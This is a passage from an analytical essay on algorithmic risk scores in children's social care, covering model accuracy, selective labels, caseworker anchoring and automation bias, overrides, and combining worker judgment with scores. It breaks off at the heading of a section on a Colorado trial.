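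A model that ranks a long list at random gets an average precision close to the share of cases with the outcome. In the pilot that share was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes, and at most 17% for the eighth. A model could therefore be much better than guesswork and still fall well short of 0.65. The researchers considered 0.65 a low benchmark and would have wanted more before a council used a model in practice. That is a reasonable standard to set before a council intrudes on families, but CYP Now's advice to ask whether predictions are "any better than guessing" does not distinguish between a model that misses the benchmark and one that contains no information.

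Ten of the 24 models had an AUC above 0.65. The researchers gave this little weight because most cases did not have the outcome, so a model can reach a respectable AUC by ranking the obviously safe cases low. These results also make it hard to argue that the models predict better than social workers. The other 14 models had lower AUCs than the 0.68 reported for social workers, although those workers were forecasting different events.

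Adding text improved some models and made others worse. Sanders told Community Care that this surprised him, because his earlier research in a single borough had found quite a large gain. He suggested that staff turnover and changes in practice alter how social workers write, so patterns in old reports no longer hold in new ones. According to CYP Now, more cases might have improved just over half of the models, but adding older ones was unlikely to help.

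The results on bias were better. At the Oxford workshop, Sanders said that none of the models showed systematic bias beyond any already in the data. If the records reflect unequal treatment, the scores may reflect it too.

The researchers measured the models against a fixed standard and did not ask social workers to forecast the same cases, so the pilot can't settle the second premise of the argument for scores. Social workers might also have missed four in five of these children. Nor did the researchers claim to have answered whether machine learning could ever work in children's services. They did show that competent people, using the records councils actually hold, could not build a model that met a standard they had set in advance.

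### Fifty flags in a thousand cases

Suppose a council scores 1,000 cases, and 100 of them will go on to have the predicted outcome. This 10% rate is an assumption, and is higher than the rate for most of the pilot's outcomes. As in the pilot, the model's recall is 20% and its precision is 40%.

| | Outcome follows | Outcome does not follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 870 | 950 |
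| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model makes 50 flags, of which 20 are right and 30 wrong, and it misses 80 children.

A worker who knew only the overall rate would put the chance of the outcome at 10%. A flag raises it to 40%, an increase the worker would be unwise to dismiss, even though most flagged families will not have the outcome. The absence of a flag lowers the chance only to 8.4% (80 out of 950), so a manager who felt reassured because Kelly's family had no flag would be making a mistake.

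With an outcome rate of 5%, closer to the rates the pilot mostly dealt with, the same recall and precision would give 25 flags, of which 10 would be right and 15 wrong, and would leave 40 children with the outcome unflagged.

The pilot's two error rates are averages over several models, so they may not match those of any single model. They also depend on the threshold, so average precision, which is calculated over the whole ranking, is a better guide to the pilot's models.

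### Xantura's reply

Wajid Shafiq, chief executive of Xantura, replied to the study in Community Care. He argued that the pilot's models had done badly because they used only social care records and left out data such as school attendance, exclusions and youth offending. Xantura's models use other sources as well. One model predicts which children on child protection plans will enter care within six to 12 months. Shafiq wrote that it predicts this "accurately more than 80% of the time" and identifies 77% of cases.

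These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and he offered no published evaluation to support them. He acknowledged that they can't be compared directly with the pilot's results because the outcomes differ. Children on protection plans are more likely to enter care than children at first referral, which usually makes high precision easier to achieve.

It is also unclear what "accurately" means. Suppose 1,000 children are on plans and 100 will enter care. A model that identifies 77% of cases finds 77 of them. If Shafiq means that 80% of flags are right, the model makes about 96 flags and only 19 are wrong, which would be impressive. If he means that 80% of all its predictions are right, it makes 254 flags and 177 are wrong. It would then be right about 800 children, fewer than the 900 a model would get right by flagging nobody, though it might still be useful.

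To check the claim, an independent evaluator would need to know how many children the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly and missed at the threshold the council uses. The cases should come from a later period than those Xantura used to build the model. It would also help to know how well a simple rule, such as one based on age and previous plans, does on the same children, because the claim is partly that the extra data are worth having. None of this would require publishing families' records or, necessarily, the model's code.

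Hackney, in east London, is the best-known council to have stopped using Xantura's software. The council said that problems with data quality meant it could not justify further investment, according to an earlier Community Care article. Shafiq says the models performed about as well as those he was citing, but wider issues prevented effective use. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model may do well in a test and still fail in a council whose records are late or incomplete. Shafiq says Hackney stopped using the software in 2017, while Community Care says it stopped in late 2019.

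### Whether more data would help

Shafiq's central claim is that wider data would make the forecasts much better. The Fragile Families Challenge, a large American exercise, gives some reason to doubt this. It gave researchers a vast amount of data on families whom an earlier study had followed for years, and asked them to predict six outcomes, including eviction and material hardship. It received 160 submissions. MDRC, an American social policy research organisation, reports that even the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a regression using four variables an expert had picked.

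The Danish results were more encouraging, and they also suggest that wider data isn't needed. The researchers' model did nearly as well with the information caseworkers could legally see as with everything available to the researchers, and a short list of variables also gave good predictions. Extensive national registers therefore can't fully explain why the model ranked cases so well. Its performance may have more to do with what it had to predict, and with caseworkers' decisions following recorded facts fairly closely.

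In a more local test, Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues (2023) trained models on 14,360 records of young people whom Leicestershire County Council had assessed for early help between 2019 and 2022 (*Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning*). Most of the information was about education, including absence, exclusion, special needs and free school meals, so it included some of the sources Shafiq says the pilot lacked. The models predicted whether the council would give early help support, which it did in 33% of cases.

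On cases it hadn't seen, the chosen model had an AUC of 0.63, recall of 83% and precision of 38%. It achieved that recall by flagging most of the young people. Of every 1,000, it would flag about 720, and only about 275 of those would receive early help support. Flagging all 1,000 would have given a precision of 33%, so the model was only a small improvement on flagging everyone.

The researchers had lowered the threshold to get this recall. In earlier validation runs at the standard threshold of 50%, the same kind of model found only 16% of the young people who received support, and half of those it flagged did receive it. The model's ranking was mediocre in both cases, and moving the threshold only changed which mistakes it made. A second model predicted whether the council would offer a lesser form of help. Of the young people it flagged, 61% received that help, only slightly above the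 57% of all the young people who did.

The Leicestershire result doesn't refute Shafiq, because those models had no comparable set of social care histories and predicted something else. But adding school data to a model clearly doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Lima Neto and colleagues thought a score might be useful alongside the case notes at triage, but said that letting AI drive referrals or decide who gets help would be unjustifiable.

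No English council or supplier appears to have published a full validation of a children's services model in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent British work is a Welsh study, *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, which linked health, education and social care data on 26,820 children receiving services. Its best model reached an AUC of 0.75, better than the Leicestershire result, but it predicts mental health problems, not abuse or neglect. In the wider literature, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) reviewed 37 studies of predictive analytics in children's social care in *Beware the algorithm* and found that most models came with limited information on how developers built them or how often they were wrong.

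### Records of what services did

Even a model with excellent published accuracy figures might predict harm poorly. All eight outcomes in the What Works pilot were things that services recorded or did. The Leicestershire models predicted the council's own triage decisions. If triage staff had been turning away families who needed help, a perfectly accurate model would have predicted those decisions, and the evaluation would have counted each prediction as correct.

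The accuracy of risk scores is hardest to check for closed cases. A council usually learns something about the children in a family it investigates, but after closing a referral it may hear nothing more unless someone refers the family again. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which children's outcomes are known.

Suppose a council closes 600 referrals, and 30 of the children later suffer harm, but only 10 come back to its attention. Researchers using the council's records would count a flag on any of the other 20 children as a false positive, and a failure to flag them as a success. So when researchers say that the pilot's models missed four in five children "at risk", they mean children with a recorded outcome. Nobody knows what share of all the children who came to harm the models would have found.

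Using re-referral as the outcome does not solve this. In *Predictors of re-referral to children's social care services*, Goldacre, Jones and colleagues analysed 3.4 million closed episodes in England and noted that there may be good reasons for a family to come back. A mother might ring the council again because her last social worker was helpful, or avoid it for years because the last one wasn't.

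*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports an audit of a national child welfare model in southern South America, which scores children every month and suggests alerts for the top 5%. The score estimates how close a child is to a particular administrative intervention, but local offices are told that it measures the child's vulnerability.

The model's AUC was 0.94, yet at the alert threshold it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. If one in 200 children were separated, the model would flag 500 of every 10,000 children, and only about 37 of those flagged would be separated. As in the What Works pilot, the AUC is high in large part because the model scores many children about whom nobody was ever worried, and these children are easy to rank low.

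Records also leave some children out. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high score. The auditors thought migrant children were probably underrepresented in the data because many had no national identification number. They also thought these children were plausibly at higher risk. In England, the more common concern is that families who depend on public services leave more records and so look riskier. Keddell (2026), in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*, describes this as a standing dispute in which promoters claim greater accuracy and critics argue that scores built on past data entrench social bias.

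Developers can partly address this problem by testing whether the score also predicts bad outcomes that other organisations record. Rosholm and colleagues did this with twenty measures, including crime, physical and mental health, and school absence, and found strong correlations with their model's predictions. Their conclusions held when they adjusted for age, which they did because Danish authorities mostly remove teenagers and newborn babies, while maltreatment occurs at all ages.

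This makes it unlikely that the Danish score reflects only caseworkers' habits. But poverty, illness and disability can also lead to hospital visits and missed school, so a score could predict these outcomes without identifying abuse in particular. Rosholm and colleagues accept that they can't claim to predict maltreatment directly, because they can't observe it.

### What a group can tell us about Kelly

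Some critics think risk scores are misconceived because you can't learn anything about an individual from statistics about a group. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a campaign page against such systems, says they are based on a misunderstanding of what risk means for an individual as opposed to a population. Kelly's score might mean that, of 100 past families with similar records, 40 had a child removed. But Kelly will either keep her children or lose them, and what happened to those families doesn't affect the outcome.

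The usual reply is that all forecasting relies on similar cases. A social worker who worries because Mia doesn't go to her mother when frightened has learned from research, training or earlier families what that can mean. If past cases were irrelevant to Kelly, a social worker's experience would be irrelevant too. Dawes, Faust and Meehl used the example of Russian roulette. Someone forced to play once would still choose a gun with one bullet over a gun with five, because the frequencies matter even for a single pull of the trigger.

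I think this reply defeats the objection in its general form, but the roulette example is a little too convenient because everyone agrees on the number of chambers. Kelly belongs to many groups at once: parents with rent arrears, parents whose home the police have visited, and parents who called the police themselves and have a grandmother living nearby. The rate of removal may be different in each group. A model's comparison is limited to what the database contains, while a worker who visits can use facts that nobody has entered. But she may have known only three or four families like Kelly's, and the one that ended badly may stand out in her memory.

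Forecasting what someone will do is also different from having grounds to act against her. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo where only 499 of the 1,000 spectators had paid. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have got in without paying, but most people think a court would be wrong to order one of them to pay on that basis alone. Similarly, a 40% score could be a good reason to ring Jordan's school or visit sooner, but it is not evidence that anyone has hurt Mia.

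### Whether accuracy should settle it

Even if a future model predicted better than social workers on the same English cases, the third premise, that accuracy should settle the matter, would be too strong. A forecast doesn't determine what to do about a family, and a council can use a score alongside its workers' judgment. Because workers and scores may make different mistakes, the accuracy of each alone may be a poor guide to how well they do together. Researchers have to test the combination in trials.

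A model's accuracy can vary with the child's age. The Leicestershire model for lesser forms of help missed 3% of the young people over twelve and a half who received it, but 38% of the children under seven and a half. A council could truthfully report that the model had a recall of about 80%, meaning that it identified about 80% of those who received help, but a worker who relied on that figure for a child under seven and a half would be badly misled.

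## Anchoring: how far a score pulls the social worker's view

A model's accuracy determines how much weight a social worker should give its flag, but she may give it more. Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen shifts their later estimate further than it should as evidence. A worker who becomes more worried after seeing a flag may be right to, so to identify anchoring we need to know how much the flag should have changed her view.

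### How far a flag should move an estimate

In the example of 1,000 cases, a flag was six times as common in cases with the outcome (20 out of 100) as in cases without it (30 out of 900). By Bayes' rule, a worker who sees a flag should multiply her odds by that ratio:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 6

Suppose Kelly's social worker has visited, spoken to the school and come away fairly reassured. She puts the chance of the outcome at 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98. Then she opens the file and sees a flag. Her odds should rise to 12 to 98, or about 11%. The same calculation gives these results for other starting points:

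| Estimate before looking | After seeing a flag | After seeing no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 72% | 26% |
| 50% | 86% | 45% |

The model's average for flagged cases is 40%, which is the right estimate only for someone who started at 10% because they knew nothing about the family except the overall rate. If Kelly's worker moves from 2% to 40%, she has multiplied her odds by about 33 instead of six, and the flag has replaced what she learned on the visit.

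Even 11% may be too high. Multiplying by six assumes that the flag is independent evidence, but Kelly's flag may rest on the rent arrears, the police call-out and the health visitor's old concern. If the worker has already taken these into account, she would be counting them twice. The more of the model's information she has already weighed, the less the flag should move her. The overlap is often hard to judge, because a bare score doesn't show which records produced it.

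### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

A worker who moves her estimate to 11% and rings the GP to check something is updating reasonably, but she is anchored if she settles on 30% and can't point to anything that justifies the extra worry.

Automation bias is following a machine's output while neglecting evidence against it. Suppose a police officer tells the social worker that the call-out on Kelly's record was to the flat next door. She knows the flag may rest partly on a mistake, but she presses for an enquiry anyway because the family is flagged. Researchers call this an error of commission. She would make an error of omission if she ignored Mia's bruise because the family had no flag.

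Confirmation bias affects which facts a social worker looks for. A worker who reads the flag in her car before the visit might spend the hour asking about the boyfriend and the arrears, and never find out that a grandmother lives nearby and has the children three nights a week. Her estimate might follow sensibly from her notes, but the notes are one-sided. This may be harder to correct than anchoring, because a manager who reads the notes later can't tell what she didn't ask.

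Anchoring can bias how someone looks for evidence. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* describes how a figure such as "AI content: 87%" on a detection report could anchor a teacher's judgment before she has read the essay closely. She may then look for signs that a machine wrote it.

Researchers usually can't tell from a real case whether a worker has moved her estimate too far toward the score, because nobody knows what her estimate should have been. They can judge this more easily when they know that some of the scores are wrong.

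### The fault in Allegheny's scores

For a time, hotline staff in Allegheny County saw some wrong risk scores because some of the database queries behind the Family Screening Tool mistakenly returned zeros, which could leave parts of a family's history out of the calculation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared both sets with the decisions staff made up to December 2017. They excluded families already under investigation and reports that the county was legally required to investigate, which left 11,802 referrals in which staff had a score and could choose whether to investigate. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately giving staff wrong information about children who might be in danger.

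Staff took notice of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the referrals that the model would have put in its top category. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such referrals, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

Still, staff decisions overall followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. When the correct score put a family in the top category, staff were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score, even if the fault had lowered the score for removal by more than 12 points.

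These investigations also seem to have been worthwhile by the county's standards. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

The evidence on wrong flags is less reassuring. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a referral that the screen had placed in the top category. They investigated 66% of all referrals in that category and 57% of those placed there by mistake. The researchers took this gap as a sign that staff could recognise some wrong flags.

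That conclusion rests on very few families. In 2022 the same researchers published a longer analysis, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a slightly different sample with only 41 wrongly flagged referrals. If the earlier sample had a similar number, the margin of error on the 57% would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the gap could easily be due to chance. After controlling for the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker, the 2022 analysis found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high when a referral was wrongly flagged. This result was not significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (*p* = 0.02). But those investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services, and the researchers say the results hint at automation bias.

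It makes sense that staff would find it easier to correct a score that was too low. If the screen shows a 9 and the file shows three earlier investigations, something is obviously wrong. A score that is too high may give staff nothing to notice. But Bushway and colleagues found the reverse in a 2012 study of Maryland courts, described in the 2022 paper. Human error had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations for violent offences. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. Experts who correct errors in one direction may therefore miss them in the other, and which direction they miss seems to depend on the setting.

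The Allegheny study is good evidence that staff don't simply follow the score, but it is much weaker evidence about anchoring, because nobody recorded what staff thought before they saw the score, and the researchers could observe only a yes-or-no decision. A low score might have lowered a screener's estimate from 60% to 45% without changing her decision to investigate.

The errors also weren't random, since the researchers could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been in more danger than their correct scores suggested, and staff may simply have heard something alarming on the phone. Most errors were small, so the displayed score was usually still a reasonable guide.

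The tool may also have influenced staff in a way that this comparison can't measure. After it arrived, they investigated more of the highest-risk families, even though the fault often hid the flag. The researchers suggest that the tool may have drawn attention to families' past contact with services in general. If so, a model can change what workers look for even when they don't follow its number. For a family like Kelly's, with a thick file but fairly reassuring current circumstances, that could matter as much as anchoring.

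### Experiments with written cases

In a vignette experiment, participants read a description of a case, and the researcher randomly assigns the score each one sees. Trail (2024), in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, tested about 250 Americans with experience of child welfare or juvenile law. Most were practising lawyers. Ten were judges and 13 were law students, and none took part as a social worker.

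Participants read about Jonas, aged ten, and Carlos, aged five, in two disputed neglect cases based on real ones from Texas. They imagined they were the judge and rated, on a six-point scale, how likely they were to take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. Then they saw a low, medium or high risk score and answered the same questions again.

Compared with a low score, a high score raised support for state custody by about 0.6 points for Jonas and 0.8 for Carlos. It lowered support for leaving the boys with their mothers by about 0.9 points for Jonas and 0.8 for Carlos. First answers were still the best predictor of second answers, so most people adjusted their view rather than abandoning it. Their confidence hardly changed. For the custody decision on Jonas, it averaged 3.5 out of 5 before people saw the score and 3.6 afterward.

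These are fairly large shifts for a single number, but they don't establish anchoring. Trail told participants the algorithm was 90% accurate, which he says none of the models he discusses has reached. Anyone who believed this had good reason to change their view a lot. Testing for anchoring would require telling participants the score's real accuracy and checking whether they changed their views more than that accuracy justified.

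Trail also argues that even a medium score of 10 pushed participants towards removal. The published comparison doesn't show this, because it compares the medium score with the low one. The difference could have arisen because the low score made participants less willing to remove the child, while the medium score had no effect. A group that answered twice without seeing any score would have shown whether the medium score changed participants' views.

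There is very little comparable work with child protection workers. *Framing Family Risk in Child Protection* (2026) was a randomised vignette survey of 411 social workers, but it varied how the case was told and did not test a risk score. Experiments like Trail's would be cheap to run with English social workers, and a wrong score would not put any real family at risk.

### Live decisions

Studies of workers making real decisions mostly find smaller effects than Trail did. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States where teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families but had no clear effect on decisions about high-risk families. The effects were modest and faded over time.

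Vaithianathan's research centre helps to develop tools of this kind, but the two researchers are frank about the weaknesses of their evidence. Timestamps from before the tool was introduced were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings, so the researchers couldn't check whether the morning and afternoon meetings had already differed.

Their other test is closer to a test of anchoring. The screen showed a coloured band as well as a score. Because the researchers had the model's underlying probabilities, they could compare families just below and just above each cut-off, whose predicted risk was almost the same. If the label itself influenced decisions, they should have changed sharply at the cut-off. At most cut-offs they didn't, but when the band changed from orange ("high") to red ("very high"), teams became more likely to investigate and to choose the more formal type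 of investigation. Investigations also fell unexpectedly where "very low" became "low", which is hard to explain and is a reason for some caution about the other results.

Other field trials differ on whether a score changes decisions about the highest-risk children. In *Better Together?*, workers with access to the tool investigated children with the highest scores no more often than workers without it. But in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records approved more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. In that trial of 4,752 referrals, access to the score also reduced later reports of maltreatment, according to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. Some of the supervisors' response was therefore probably justified, so anchoring probably does not explain all of it.

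Workers can also disagree when they see the same score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior hotline workers were far more likely than others to send a referral for investigation, even when the score and other features of the case were the same. Experience would make less difference if everyone relied mainly on the score. But the score could still have anchored the senior workers, since each worker may start from a different view and move some way towards it.

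### When the pull should be strongest

Heavy caseloads are a concern because research from other fields, cited in the 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. A social worker with 25 families and a court report due may treat a flag as a substitute for reading the file. Haim and Vaithianathan found only modest effects in the American screening teams, even though they estimated that the teams had no more than about 15 minutes per referral on average. However, these teams discussed each case, while a social worker working alone has nobody to question the score with.

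A score probably also sways a social worker more when she has had little contact with the family, but at that stage it often deserves more weight. A screening worker who has only a brief phone message may reasonably raise her estimate of the risk to 40% when she sees a flag. After two visits and a proper reading of the file, the same jump would usually be a mistake. A flag that stays on the file therefore becomes more likely to mislead her as she learns more, unless she remembers to give it less weight.

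A social worker's judgment probably also depends on whether she sees the score before or after the case file. If she sees the score first, she has no estimate of her own to compare it with, and she may read the file as an explanation of the score. For example, if she expects danger, she can see a pattern of violence in police call-outs that might otherwise look like a mother asking for help. However, none of the field studies compared workers who saw the score first with workers who saw it last.

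A flag can also have too much influence even when no individual is anchored. Suppose Kelly's worker correctly moves from 2% to 11% and tells her manager that she is "a bit worried". The manager takes the 11% as the worker's view of the family apart from the flag, sees the flag on the file and multiplies the odds by six again, which gives about 42%. Each made a sensible adjustment, but together they counted the flag twice. The risk is greater at a child protection conference, where several professionals may have seen the same flag. The worker can avoid this by saying whether her estimate already includes the score.

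### Recording a judgment first

The most natural remedy is for the worker to write down her own estimate and reasons before she sees the score, then record any change and why she made it. She can then compare the score with her own estimate, knowing that her original notes weren't written to fit it. The records would also let council managers see if workers regularly raised their estimates after a flag, for example from 2% to 40%.

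In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, about 207 referrals, some of which came with a score. Teams with access to one were told to discuss the referral and reach an assessment before looking at the score. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the final decision.

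In one case, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse. After a score of 16 came up, a worker brought up the child's lacerations again, which might have come from scratching, and stressed that nobody had ruled out abuse. The facts had not changed, but the worker now treated the doubt as a reason to investigate. This may have been a sensible second look or a search for reasons to agree with the score, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

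When the score agreed with the team's decision, nobody questioned it. Workers said things like "makes sense" and moved on. This is a weakness of judging before seeing the score, because a team that has made a mistake may treat a matching score as independent support, even if both are based on the same misleading records.

The teams in Eiermann and colleagues' study changed two decisions when they saw the score after deciding, which suggests that it had little influence. But the study had no comparison group that saw the score first, and the teams might have paid it little attention in any order. Allegheny County may have used a similar safeguard. Trail, citing a 2018 paper, says that the county hid the score until the worker had made an initial decision, though the wrong-score study's own description of the process doesn't mention this. If Trail is right, the staff who resisted wrong scores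 in that study had already committed themselves to a view, and workers who saw the score first might do worse.

Evidence from outside child protection is limited too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer's prediction and then answered again. They changed their answers in only a minority of cases. Answering first may have made them less likely to defer to the program, but they also had good reason not to, because the researchers had told them it was right only 68% of the time. Trail's lawyers also answered first, and they still changed their answers by a fair amount. According to the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, research on asking for a person's decision before showing the machine's advice is mixed.

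Judging before seeing the score also has a drawback. A worker who has just written down a judgment may defend it, and Munro's reviews of inquiry reports found that social workers were already slow to revise their views. She could therefore end up anchored on her first impression instead of the score. When the flag contains real information, refusing to move from 2% is also a mistake, though a smaller one than moving to 40%. Asking her to record a probability and not just a decision might help, because moving from 2% to 11% is easier than announcing that she was wrong.

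The practice seems worth adopting at screening, where it would take a minute or two and the score is easy to hide until the worker has finished. It can't work the same way for early help when the flag is the reason for the visit, because the worker then knows about the flag before she knows anything else about Kelly.

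## Overriding the score, and whether worker and score do better together

A worker who writes down her own view before seeing the score will sometimes find that the two disagree, and someone then has to choose between them. An override is a staff decision that departs from what the score or its threshold indicates. If Kelly's family is flagged and the screening manager closes the referral anyway, he has overridden the flag. Sending a social worker the same afternoon to a family with a very low score would also be an override.

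Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it forecast better than a person.

An override doesn't necessarily show aversion to the score. A manager who raised his estimate of the risk from 2% to 11% when he saw the flag has taken full account of it, but he may still think 11% is too low to justify an assessment. A low override rate doesn't show that staff trust the score either, since they may have reached the same view on their own or may worry about being blamed if they depart from it.

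### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared experts with statistical rules, also gave the best-known argument for overriding a rule. He imagined a formula that predicts from a professor's habits whether he will go to the cinema on a given evening. The formula gives him a 90% chance of going tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who knew about his would reject the 90% estimate.

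The usual objection to letting workers override a score is that people see exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1989 and found that experts who saw the statistical conclusion and were free to depart from it generally did no better than the rule alone. The experts made too many exceptions, and more of these were wrong than right.

The broken leg is convincing because it is a plain fact, missing from the formula, that nearly settles the question. If the police tell the screening manager that the call-out on Kelly's record was to the flat next door, he has a similar fact, because part of what raised her score never happened. A colleague's remark that Kelly seems devoted to her children is weaker evidence. The database doesn't record devotion, but many mothers in families flagged in the past will have seemed devoted too, and the 40% figure for flagged families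 already reflects what happened to them. Kelly's devotion might be a reason to go somewhat below 40%, but not to ignore the figure.

In child protection, however, a score can leave out the reason for the phone call, which is much more ordinary information than a broken leg. *Better Together?* describes a Colorado model that uses a family's history but not the current allegation. A child with no history can therefore get a low score even when a caller reports sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history can get a high score when the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, in which case the agency shouldn't investigate. The warning about too many exceptions has less force here because, in every case, the worker has important information that the model lacks. It still applies when she discounts the family's history, which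 the model has probably weighed more consistently.

Los Angeles County has had the same problem with a scheme that uses low scores. Since July 2025 its software has picked out referrals that hotline staff accepted for investigation but that a local office might safely close. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software selected 378 of 2,005 investigations in three offices over five months. Although the rules excluded allegations such as physical and sexual abuse, staff in all three offices said that the software sometimes selected neglect referrals that clearly needed investigation, judging from the caller's account. These referrals typically scored low because the county had little history on the family.

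### Telling a good override from a bad one

Thea Snow, who researched practitioners' use of these tools, separates overrides based on expertise from those based on bias. Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a post on a government blog, gives an example of an override based on bias. A neighbour tells Molly, who is taking calls, that parents have been shouting, doors slamming and children crying regularly for three days. The tool suggests low risk. That morning Molly heard about a child who died after staff took no action on reports of shouting parents, so she sends the case for a face-to-face assessment.

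Molly's reason is poor, because one vivid death is very weak evidence about this family. But three days of crying may well justify a visit, and if the tool works only from records, the neighbour's account is new information. She could have made the right decision for a bad reason. We can't tell from a single case, or from her explanation of it, whether her overrides are any good.

To find out whether Molly is adding real information, a council would need to compare families with the same score, some of whom she treated as the score suggested and some of whom she didn't. If she is, the high-scoring families she decides to leave alone should come to less harm than high-scoring families in general. The council's own records are a poor measure of that harm, because they miss much of what happens after a case closes and can't show whether a visit prevented harm. The best evidence would therefore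 come from a trial that randomly decides which families' scores staff can see and measures harm using records from outside the council, such as a hospital's.

Without this kind of evidence, people can interpret the same overrides in opposite ways. Los Angeles reviewed 40 referrals, involving 81 Black children, that hotline staff had sent for investigation although the model put them in the lower half for risk. None included an allegation of physical or sexual abuse, and none led to a confirmed allegation or an open case. According to Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, the reviewers still thought the investigations were appropriate because many of the families needed follow-up and services. They may be right, since many of the referrals involved domestic violence. But the reviewers worked for the department they were reviewing, and a critic could object that the 40 investigations confirmed no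 allegations.

### What practitioners say they do

In England, Snow (2020) asked people working in children's services how they used algorithmic tools in their decisions. More than a third ignored the tool, and deference to it was very uncommon. Bias also persisted, which is unsurprising because a tool can't correct the bias of someone who ignores it. Snow describes the study as small, so "more than a third" may be only a few people.

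Whether those people were averse to algorithms or sensible depends on how accurate the tool was. Someone who ignores a score that is barely better than flagging everyone loses very little. *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, Snow's guide for the innovation foundation Nesta, advises public bodies on how to introduce AI tools so that practitioners embrace them and use them wisely. A council should establish that a tool is worth using before it tries to persuade practitioners to use it.

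Participants in the roundtable for the Turing and Rees Centre review heard that social workers had not used the risk scores but valued the records that the software had gathered. This is second-hand, but American developers have heard something similar. At *Emerging Insights*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, Emily Putnam-Hornstein said a supervisor had told her that the Los Angeles tool showed in one click what had taken 41. If most of the benefit comes from finding the history, a council could get it from software that brings records together without making predictions.

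The most detailed work on how staff reason about a score was done at the Allegheny hotline. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed hotline workers and watched them make decisions. Workers relied on the score more or less depending partly on what they knew about a family beyond the data, and partly on what they believed the tool did well and badly. The county had told them little about how the model produced its scores, so they developed their own theories by watching which cases scored high.

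A worker's beliefs about how the model works can lead to good overrides. If she believes that repeated referrals raise a score, she might discount a high score when the referrals come from an ex-partner in a custody dispute. But if she is wrong and the model gives those referrals hardly any weight, she will be correcting for an error that isn't in the score.

Kawakami and colleagues also found that workers knew the score didn't match their task. The score forecasts removal over the next two years, whereas a screener mainly asks whether the child is safe now. A worker who gives the forecast little weight when answering that question isn't showing algorithm aversion. These interviews explain why staff depart from scores, but they can't show whether children are safer when staff do so.

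### How two forecasts can beat one

In principle, a worker and a model can do better together because they make different mistakes. Suppose the worker's estimate and the model's each miss the true risk by a typical amount σ, neither is too high or too low on average, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The average of the two estimates then misses by about

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If the worker's estimate and the score are each typically 20 percentage points out and their errors are unrelated, their average is about 14 points out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is about 17 points out. If they always make the same mistakes, it is still 20 points out. A worker who has read the same file the model draws on is likely to share many of its errors, so her most useful contribution is what she learns from the caller or the family.

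Combining estimates can also increase the error. If the model is typically 10 points out and the worker 20, with unrelated errors, a simple average is about 11 points out, which is worse than the model alone. Giving the model four times the worker's weight would reduce the error to about 9 points, but nobody at a hotline knows the right weights, and they probably differ between types of case.

The wider evidence is discouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve results where people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone did better.

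The Colorado agency limited its model to a family's history partly for practical reasons and partly to remind workers that their expertise mattered. More data might make a score more accurate but leave the worker less to contribute, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best one to pair with a worker.

### The Colorado trial

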